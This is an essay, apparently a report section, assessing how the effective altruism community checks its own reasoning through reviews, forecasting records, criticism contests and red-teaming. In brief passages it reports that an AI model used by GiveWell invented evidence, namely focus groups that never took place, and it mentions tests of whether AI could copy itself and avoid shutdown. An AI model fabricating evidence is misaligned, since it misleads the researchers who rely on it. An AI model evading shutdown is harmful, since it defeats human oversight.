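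Sponsors also seem to influence cost-effectiveness analyses, which are closer to what effective altruists produce. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* summarises a study of 8,192 of them. Among those that industry sponsored, 78.7% put the cost of a year of healthy life below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others. This comparison is weaker than Oostrom's, because companies may simply sponsor analyses of better products. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* looks at a single class of drugs and counts the analyses that reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion:

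| Use of statins | Sponsored by industry | Other analyses |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent a first heart attack or stroke | 0 of 24 | 11 of 19 |
| To prevent another one | 0 of 30 | 2 of 16 |

Almost everyone agreed that statins were worth the money for people who were already ill. The sponsored analyses differed from the others where the answer was less clear. This pattern is worrying for anyone who funds research on existential risk.

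The comparison has limits, because a drug company earns money from a favourable result, whereas Tuna and Moskovitz don't profit when an estimate for mosquito nets comes out high. But research can go unpublished for other reasons, such as embarrassment or a feeling that a discouraging report isn't worth finishing. Funders could check for this by listing every evaluation they commissioned and checking which were made public.

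### FTX

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, tested how well the community scrutinised a donor it relied on. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and the FTX Future Fund gave large sums to longtermist projects during 2022. FTX failed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several of the community's leaders about his conduct years before. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud.

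Both findings can be true, because a reputation for unscrupulous dealing doesn't prove theft. Dependence on Bankman-Fried's money may have made leaders slower to follow up what they had heard. But professional investors with their own money at stake also missed the fraud, so the community would probably have missed it even with many donors. More donors might still have made it easier for a cautious organisation to refuse his money. The collapse left the community with fewer donors. Thorstad notes in *Billionaire philanthropy* (2024), a post that Matrice Jacobine shared on the EA Forum, that the community had relied on Bankman-Fried and now relies on Tuna and Moskovitz.

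### Journals or forums?

Independent review could in principle catch whatever funding and recruitment distort. In June 2023 Thorstad took up a complaint from *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique published that January, that effective altruists rely too much on blog posts that no outside expert has vetted. Thorstad drew six contrasts:

| | Academic journal | Effective altruist forum, blog or report |
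|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Independent scholars and publishers | Often a site or funder committed to the cause |
| When review happens | Before publication | Mostly in the comments afterwards |
| Who reviews | Specialists with a record in the field | Anyone, or people the funder chooses |
| Anonymity | Authors don't know their reviewers | Authors usually know who is criticising them |
| Reviewers' power | They can recommend rejection or demand changes | They can only advise |
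| Decision to publish | After review, often in several rounds | In effect, before review |

Anonymity matters because a named reviewer paid by a foundation has good reason to be polite. Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of some of its better-known reports. Thorstad recalls that some of the reviews were unenthusiastic and that the organisation didn't always act on them.

Thorstad cited two studies as evidence that review works. Li and Agha (2015) found that, among projects the US National Institutes of Health had funded over several decades, those with better review scores went on to produce more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that the more strongly referees at four leading economics journals had recommended a paper, the more often it was later cited.

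But citations are an imperfect measure of truth. Researchers cite papers that are fashionable, useful or famously wrong, and referees may share the tastes of those who later cite the work. Neither study compared reviewed work with unreviewed work, including forum posts that many readers had criticized in detail. The studies show that referees can predict which papers their field will value, which is a narrower skill than judging whether a claim is correct.

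Defenders of forums reply that journals are slow and that their editors are often uninterested in the questions effective altruists ask. Journals have also published many results that later studies failed to reproduce. When psychologists repeated 100 published experiments for a 2015 project, about 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. The statin analyses suggest that a journal's prestige does little to protect against bias, because analyses in high-impact journals were no less likely to favour the drugs than analyses elsewhere.

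Forums can also correct mistakes quickly. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* concluded that effective altruist funding had been falling since 2022. After readers pointed out funders the author had missed, the author added them and withdrew the conclusion. A journal might have taken a year to print the correction. But those readers already had the missing figures. They would be less likely to catch an error they all shared, or one that only a virologist would notice.

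The argument resumed in 2025 in the comments on *Disciplined iconoclasm*, which calls for effective altruists to publish more in journals, especially about whether current AI methods can lead to human-level AI. One commenter, who has published about ten academic papers related to AI, gave both the EA Forum and academia an A-minus. The commenter thought academics cite their sources more carefully but prefer conventional topics and would rather be "precisely wrong" than approximately right. The post's author gave academia an A-plus for producing nearly all of science, and the forum roughly a B-minus. These grades hardly conflict, because academia's success in particle physics is little evidence of how well its referees would judge an estimate of extinction risk.

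Journals have an argument selection problem too. The same commenter noted that most of the ten most-published authors on global catastrophic risk have some connection to effective altruism. An editor looking for a specialist to review a paper on the subject may therefore pick someone who joined the field because they already found it important. Most sceptics don't write papers on the subject. Thorstad does, but editors have rejected some of his papers because they were even more sceptical than he was. Someone who read only the journals could easily overestimate how seriously most scholars take these risks.

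### Paying outsiders to review

The Unjournal, a non-profit founded in 2023, tries to combine expert review with the openness of a forum. It chooses research that could affect important decisions, whether or not the authors asked for a review, and usually pays two experts $450 each to evaluate it. It publishes their reports and ratings and any reply from the authors. Reinstein and Jintcharadze (2025), in *The Unjournal*, put the full cost at about $1,700 per paper and report more than 55 completed sets of evaluations. Evaluators spend an average of 9.6 hours on each evaluation, according to Reinstein (2025), in *Inside The Unjournal*.

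Paying reviewers partly corrects the skew in which arguments are heard. An economist who thinks a topic unpromising would normally ignore it, but may spend a day on it for a fee. When The Unjournal asked two outside experts about Rethink Priorities' 2022 forecast for cultured meat, both thought it might be too pessimistic, whereas critics of the community usually expect insiders to be more optimistic than outsiders.

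The best case that an Unjournal review affected a large decision concerns water treatment. GiveWell has put over $145 million into it, and was strongly influenced by a 2022 analysis by Michael Kremer and colleagues that still had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal three years later. The Unjournal's evaluators found the analysis useful but identified substantial problems with its methods and cost estimates, and Kremer's team revised it. Reinstein and Jintcharadze report that GiveWell found the exchange helpful and became more confident in chlorination. The review may well have improved GiveWell's reasoning, but there is no sign that it changed where the money went, and the account comes from The Unjournal itself.

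Authors often leave their papers unchanged after evaluation. The Unjournal's *Do authors update their papers after Unjournal evaluations?* (2026) tracks 57 papers. Authors gave some response for 19 of them, and five papers show clear evidence of substantive changes. Those figures may rise, because 35 of the papers were too recent to judge or still awaiting assessment.

The Unjournal's *Authors on Unjournal evaluations* (2026) helps explain the low number. Only eight authors answered its survey, and most had not asked for a review. They rated the evaluations against other feedback they had received on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median was about 51. Several complained that the reports arrived after a journal had already accepted the paper. One pointed out that journal review is hard work but ends in a reward, which The Unjournal doesn't offer, and that The Unjournal publishes harsh criticism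 that journals generally keep private.

The Unjournal replies that readers will allow for this, since unbiased reviews can't lower people's opinion of papers on average. That is true on average, but a young researcher with one important paper has more to lose from a bad public review than to gain from a good one. The Unjournal therefore lets early-career authors ask for a delay before it publishes its reviews. *Just Ask the Model* notes that The Unjournal's evaluators differ substantially in their ratings, so a paper's ratings can depend a good deal on who reviews it. The Unjournal can't block or change a paper, so it depends on funders reading its reviews before they decide.

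## How have the community's testable predictions turned out?

A reviewer can judge whether a forecast is well argued, but has to wait for the outcome to learn whether it was right. Effective altruists have written down thousands of forecasts with numbers and dates, and enough have now come due to be worth checking.

### How to score a forecast

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives a hundred events a 70% chance each, about 70 of them will happen. A single forecast tells us very little about calibration, because events with a 70% chance often don't happen.

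The *Brier score* is a broader measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a grantmaker gives a 90% chance that a charity will hire a director by June and a 60% chance that a law will pass by December. The charity hires its director, but the law doesn't pass.

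- Director: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Law: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The average is 0.185. Someone who said 50% both times would have scored 0.25. If the grantmaker had been 90% sure of the law too, the score would have been 0.41, because squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily.

A person who always says 50%, about events of which half happen, is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone. They lack *resolution*, the ability to tell the events that will happen from those that won't. When half of the events happen, the two qualities combine like this:

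Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + 0.25

### Forecasts about grants

Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could add forecasts to their written grant recommendations. One staff member gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 such forecasts. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false.

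The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, except when staff were more than 90% confident that something would happen. Those events happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. Events given an average probability of 6% happened 12% of the time. A reader of Open Philanthropy's version on the EA Forum pointed out that several small errors all suggested overconfidence. Prieto agreed, and fitted a line to the results. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's line would have a slope of 1, and the slope here was probably between 0.77 and just under 1.

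The overall Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Miscalibration added just 0.004 to the score, so the problem was low resolution (0.037), meaning that the forecasts did little to separate events that happened from events that didn't. Sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did, would give about the same resolution. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that good resolution takes research, whereas staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored about 0.21 in their first year, but they answered different questions and could revise their forecasts.

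The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, which left room for generous readings of ambiguous results. Some forecasts were about opinions, such as one that gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Longer-range forecasts were no less accurate, but only 13% of all forecasts looked four or more years ahead, and staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard.

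These results suggest that Open Philanthropy's staff had a fair idea of how much they knew about their grantees. The results are much weaker evidence of what the grants achieved, since a charity can hire people in two countries on schedule without helping anyone. They also don't show whether staff were too optimistic, because Prieto did not separate forecasts of good outcomes from forecasts of bad ones.

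GiveWell later did a similar exercise with 660 forecasts it had made about grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved. It considered its score reasonable but thought its forecasting still needed a lot of work.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts about grants rarely concern the questions that divide effective altruists from their critics, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to 169 people over four months. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 89 of them were superforecasters, and the other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar subjects.

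A *superforecaster* is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments on short-range questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on one of the institute's later projects, gives two ways to qualify, neither of which involves predicting anything a century ahead: finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or forecasting very accurately on a public website.

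The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts, so they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the others' forecasts. The table gives the main results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

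| Chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The two groups agreed about asteroids (last row), which have a long record of past impacts, but differed by a factor of seven or eight about AI and nuclear war, which have no such record. This suggests that the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything.

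#### Why hardly anyone changed their mind

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

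The first of these findings has another explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it passes some threshold of ability would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain without some bias. But the sceptics didn't change their views either, so if the diagnosis of bias is right, it may well apply to them too.

Many participants also dropped out, including 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters. Readers discussed these rates in the comments on the institute's announcement. One participant remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply and having about a dozen teammates, most with anonymous usernames.

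A smaller follow-up removed some of these obstacles. The institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried that AI was a serious threat and half sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group began at a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.1%, and they barely converged. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups together, but the best one it found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The groups disagreed largely about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some AI disaster at 30% and the worried group at 40%. These disasters included extinction and also the loss of half the population together with a large fall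 in wellbeing.

The exact figures deserve little trust. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, but the survey did not test this.

### Who was right about AI?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). It highlighted four results on tests of AI, all better than either group had expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each result.

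| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 4. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined evidence is much weaker than the factor of about 65 they would give if they were independent.

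The experts did no better over the whole set of 38 questions. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but showed no sign of beating the current-trend rule.

Experts made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Argument selection could lead experts to expect faster change in both fields.

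The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so these scores are little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction.

#### The record up to late 2026

AI has continued to outpace most forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and concluded that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

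Expertise did not help much in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

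Todd has a stake in this conclusion, because 80,000 Hours has bet nearly everything on AI mattering soon. But anyone can check the test scores and revenues, and Todd reports several mistakes of his own.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy experts and superforecasters every month. In April and May 2026 it asked them to predict the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a new model could manage three hours and six minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

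The same panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than the *AI 2027* forecasters expect automated AI research. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters no longer look more cautious than experts. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition and different participants, they put advanced AI at 2060, fourteen years later than the experts did.

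80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every type of expert it reviewed had moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. Repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign, because forecasters who take account of everything they know shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. A run of surprises can be bad luck, but it may also mean that people react too little to each surprise.

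### From fast progress to extinction

AI has mostly advanced faster than even fairly bullish forecasters expected, although progress was at first slower than *AI 2027* predicted. If fear or excitement had inflated effective altruists' expectations, AI would probably have fallen short of them, so this is evidence against the charge that they expected rapid progress merely out of fear or wishful thinking. It doesn't show that everyone who expected rapid progress reasoned well, because a prediction made out of fear can still be correct.

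This evidence is also indirect, because AI experts and effective altruists only partly overlap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' better record on AI therefore comes partly from people outside the community. The institute compared accuracy by expertise, not by meetup attendance.

Being right about progress also settles only part of the argument about extinction:

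chance of extinction from AI = chance of powerful AI × chance of extinction if it arrives

Suppose a superforecaster reached the 0.38% estimate of extinction risk by giving powerful AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2100 and extinction a 0.54% chance if it does. If recent progress persuaded them that powerful AI was certain to arrive by then, their estimate would rise to 0.54%, still less than a fifth of the experts' 3%. Faster progress might also raise the chance of extinction if powerful AI arrives, by leaving less time to make it safe, but we can't tell by how much from scores on mathematics tests.

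### Some failed predictions

This section uses GiveWell's five lookbacks and Todd's review because they report hits as well as misses, and any group can look foolish if judged only by its worst predictions. A forecast counts as a miss if the measured result differed from it by a factor of at least 1.5, or if the forecaster gave less than a 10% chance to something that happened. This rule leaves out deaths averted because nobody counted them.

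| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell: cost of enrolling a child with New Incentives | $40 | About $20 |
| GiveWell: people using Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers | About 5 million | About 2 million |
| Todd: AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
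| Todd: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027 | 7% chance | OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd also judged that three or four looser predictions from March 2025 had been too slow. Todd had assumed that AI progress might fall back towards its slower pre-2024 pace, and had corrected for this by the end of 2025.

Only the dispenser forecast made a favoured project look better than it was, which is the kind of error critics of effective altruism would predict. Todd underestimated AI even though 80,000 Hours' priorities depend on its importance. But five misses by two forecasters are a very small sample, and people who publicly score their own forecasts are probably more careful than those who don't, so the forecasts that nobody has scored may be worse.

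### Forecasts over decades

The longest of these forecasts looked only a few years ahead, while many longtermist projects depend on what will happen over decades. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge whether they had come true.

A rare exception began in 1988, when Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked again and added questions about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last forecasts came due in 2022.

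A forecaster's score is roughly the chance that they rated a country that became a nuclear power as likelier to do so than one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons at 25 years, and generalists 0.89. Borders were harder to predict, and specialists had no advantage there even at five years.

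Some forecasts over 25 years can be accurate. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they note that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. They also had few participants, who answered in a hurry, and they measured expertise crudely. Extinction differs from both of their subjects because forecasters have no earlier cases to learn from.

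People can also make arithmetic mistakes when they forecast over long periods. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to about 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up, and some give 1% as the chance for the whole century. An expert with a sensible estimate of next year's risk could therefore give a poor forecast for 2100.

The study does offer some evidence on whether specialists exaggerate the dangers they research. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, notes that specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons especially because they raised fewer false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues had thought that specialists might exaggerate threats, because alarm makes their field seem important.

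In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, while 41 superforecasters gave 1%. Specialists' better record in older forecasts of which countries would build nuclear weapons is a reason not to dismiss the experts as alarmists, but predicting whether anyone will use those weapons is a different skill. The specialists' advantage also disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the older forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022. Their good record therefore depends partly on that war not having happened, and nobody knows how likely it was.

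## Which reforms have been proposed, and do they work?

Predictions about extinction by 2100 can't be checked in time to be useful, so most proposed reforms try to find mistakes before the outcome is known. Effective altruists have paid strangers to criticise them, looked for flaws in their own research, commissioned outside reviews and had people who disagree work together. Some of these efforts changed where money went, but for most of the others, the only evidence of success is that people took part.

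### Paying for criticism

Analysts tend not to look for faults in conclusions they like, and outsiders have little reason to spend a week checking someone else's spreadsheet unless there is a prize for it. In 2022 GiveWell held its Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses, and it identified 100 suggestions in the 49 entries. It paid out $119,500 in total, including two first prizes of $20,000 each, eight prizes of $5,000 and 39 of $500. The remaining $20,000 went to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose critique of GiveWell's deworming model had helped to inspire the contest.

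GiveWell expected the contest entries to shift some money between programmes but probably not to add or remove any recommended charity. It guessed that the deworming critique alone would have influenced between $2 million and $8 million of funding, a good return on a $20,000 prize. Noah Haber's proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic estimate won a first prize, but GiveWell rejected the proposal a year later.

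The other first prize went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who examined the model for chlorine dispensers. They wanted GiveWell to include another trial, revise the ages at which the programme prevents deaths, discount future benefits and fix a probable error in a formula. GiveWell thought these changes would move its estimate by 5–10%. None of the suggestions that GiveWell listed concerned the much larger error in the number of users. A contest can expose errors in what an organisation publishes, but contestants could hardly have found this one, which surveyors discovered by visiting the villages.

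The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, also in 2022, invited critiques of anything in effective altruism. It drew 341 submissions and paid $120,000 to the best 31. The top three prizes went to a reconstruction of GiveWell's models, a review of a well-known forecast of AI progress and a new framework for population ethics.

#### Did the judges reward what they already liked?

In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that the contest's judging criteria would discourage some criticism. The organisers had said they wanted work that changed their minds about something important, but they also planned to look for particular virtues, such as being focused and constructive. Mowshowitz argued that judges who wanted their minds changed should ask only whether that had happened, because asking for constructive suggestions discourages people who can see a problem but not a solution.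 He also listed 21 assumptions, including utilitarianism and an emphasis on what can be measured, that entrants would feel pressure not to question.

The results partly support this. By one reader's count, only four of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism as such, while the rest dealt with particular models, arguments or organisations. Before FTX collapsed, one losing entry warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Passing it over looks bad in hindsight, but a few of the 310 losing entries were bound to look prophetic later.

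The judges did reward some criticism of powerful organisations. One runner-up argued that Open Philanthropy had spent $200 million on criminal justice reform that did less good than its global health grants, and another listed failures at the Centre for Effective Altruism, to which several judges had ties. Mowshowitz's own essay received an honourable mention.

A judge who had read 170 of the entries suggested another explanation, that fundamental challenges rarely change people's minds on first reading but may do so over about three years. If so, any prize for changing the judges' minds within a few weeks will favour smaller corrections, however fair the judges are. A panel of informed outsiders could test for bias by ranking the same entries without seeing the first panel's choices. If the outsiders also ranked the fundamental critiques near the bottom, those entries were probably weaker.

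*Getting it right* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that people reason largely to defend what they already believe, so a group corrects its mistakes only if its members disagree and can say so publicly. Thorstad credits effective altruists with often meeting that condition. At least 115 posts on the EA Forum discuss Thorstad's work, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a $225,000 contest for critiques of its views on AI. Thorstad admits to doing less than half as much to invite criticism, but adds that many critics feel they could have been treated better.

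These figures measure attention to criticism, and a community can read its critics carefully without changing any grants. *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, a post on the EA Forum, also warns that replying to critics can feel urgent and important when it often isn't. At one working day each, the 341 contest entries would take one person about a year and a half.

### Looking for one's own mistakes

*Red-teaming* means assigning people to look for errors in a piece of work. An organisation's own staff, unlike contestants, can see its unpublished data and telephone its grantees. GiveWell red-teamed its four top charities in 2023 and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. Two years later, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* described what had changed as a result. The table lists five of the findings.

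| What GiveWell found | Effect on its estimates | Effect on grants |
|---|---|---|
| It had underestimated malaria in Chad | Up | Over $29 million of new funding |
| It had overestimated the disease burden in Anambra, Nigeria | Down | It did not renew a net campaign |
| 25–30% of young children would use nets from other sources, not 5–10% | Nets down by 20–25% | None |
| The unvaccinated share of Nigerian children was falling more slowly than assumed | New Incentives up by 8–20% | None reported |
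| Vitamin A and the antibiotic azithromycin prevent some of the same deaths | Vitamin A down by about 15% | None reported |

GiveWell estimates that red-teaming led it to make about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and stopped about $20 million that it would have made, out of a total of roughly $340 million. No other reform has such good evidence that it changed decisions. But the estimate depends on GiveWell's guess about what it would have done without red-teaming.

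Most of the effect came from comparing several sources for figures on deaths and disease, where GiveWell had previously relied mainly on one. This exposed errors in both directions, and correcting them added more grants than it removed, which fits noisy data better than wishful thinking. The result also shows that red-teaming, unlike checks on past grants, can find good programmes that an evaluator has wrongly passed over.

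Progress on the other problems has been uneven. GiveWell scored itself between 4 and 8 out of 10 on each of the 14 issues, with the lowest score for effects that its models may leave out, such as how vaccination changes the spread of disease.

#### Using AI as the critic

Thorough red-teaming can take staff weeks, so GiveWell tried giving part of the work to AI. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes its tests on six kinds of programme between May and September 2025. Researchers gave a model their reports and a summary of the academic literature. They told it to draft 20 to 30 criticisms, discard those the reports already covered and keep the best 15.

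About 85% of the model's criticisms were misunderstandings or unlikely to matter. Its output also contained made-up evidence, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. But some of the criticisms were good. One was that programmes weigh malnourished children when they are at their worst and again when they leave, so some of the apparent recovery would have happened without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimates. Another was that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that researchers attribute to nets.

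Each report took staff about 75 minutes, mostly to read the output. If 15% of a report's 15 criticisms are useful, each useful one takes roughly 33 minutes of staff time. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the useful share had risen to about 30%, which would halve that time. The models GiveWell tested are now more than a year old, so the 15% figure probably understates what AI can do today.

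In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a software developer argues that the limitations came more from how GiveWell organised the task than from the model, and describes an open-source alternative whose first phase cost about $30 to run. One reader wondered whether the alternative's models had already seen GiveWell's published findings, which would make the test too easy. GiveWell replied that it had since built a system of several cooperating AI agents that did better than its original one.

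AI is most useful on the topics that people have studied least. GiveWell's malaria team rarely learned anything new about nets from it, but the syphilis researcher used it to find studies that the team had not yet examined. This is encouraging for research on existential risk, where few people check anyone's work. However, a model given only the community's own reports may repeat their assumptions. GiveWell's staff could also dismiss the AI's bad criticisms only because they knew the evidence well.

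### Evaluating the evaluators

Staff who red-team their own organisation are not independent of it. In 2021 Linchuan Zhang proposed that the community pay relatively independent people to assess its core organisations, because the organisations were doing most of these assessments themselves.

Giving What We Can has since taken on part of this job. It examines other evaluators and decides whether donors can rely on their recommendations. It covered seven evaluators' programmes in 2023 and 2024, and some of its verdicts were unwelcome:

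- Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* announced that it would not include the global health fund run by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving.
- In the same round it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' list of recommended charities, but did endorse that organisation's separate programme of grants to animal advocates.
- Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* kept GiveWell but declined, for now, to rely on the Happier Lives Institute, because of doubts about its process and not about its charities.

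In the second case, an outside review changed an organisation's work. In a reply accompanying Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, Animal Charity Evaluators expressed disappointment about its charity list but said it had adjusted its grants programme after the previous year's review. The reviewers then judged that the new grants met their standard. This is encouraging, although an organisation that knows its reviewers' criteria may learn to meet them without doing more good.

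Giving What We Can is also only partly an outsider. It says it drew on research by Open Philanthropy, the Global Priorities Institute and others to choose the three cause areas it covers. It can therefore catch a careless animal charity evaluator more easily than a mistake in the community's list of causes.

The reviews are also oldest in the areas where feedback is weakest. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, the most recent reports on two funds that work on catastrophic risks date from 2023, though Giving What We Can plans new evaluations in that area this year. The same update counts only nine public evaluators with the equivalent of at least three full-time staff. In such a small field, qualified reviewers who have never worked with the people under review are hard to find.

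### Making opponents work together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together, so that neither side can choose a test that suits it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a version of this as a follow-up to its tournament, bringing together sceptics and people worried about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

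| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, and the worried group's estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times. Many participants did not attribute their change to the discussions. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. A lack of effort doesn't explain it either, although the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant only 31.

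The project did identify where the two sides disagree. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap by 2030 was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A funder could use this information to pay for tests that at least one side would take seriously.

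Less reassuringly, each side would learn a lot from hearing that its own peers had changed their minds. This may be reasonable, since peers notice evidence that one has missed, but it also means that members of each side may wait for one another to change their minds first. Open Philanthropy funded the project and its staff helped recruit the worried participants, who may therefore not be typical of everyone who fears AI.

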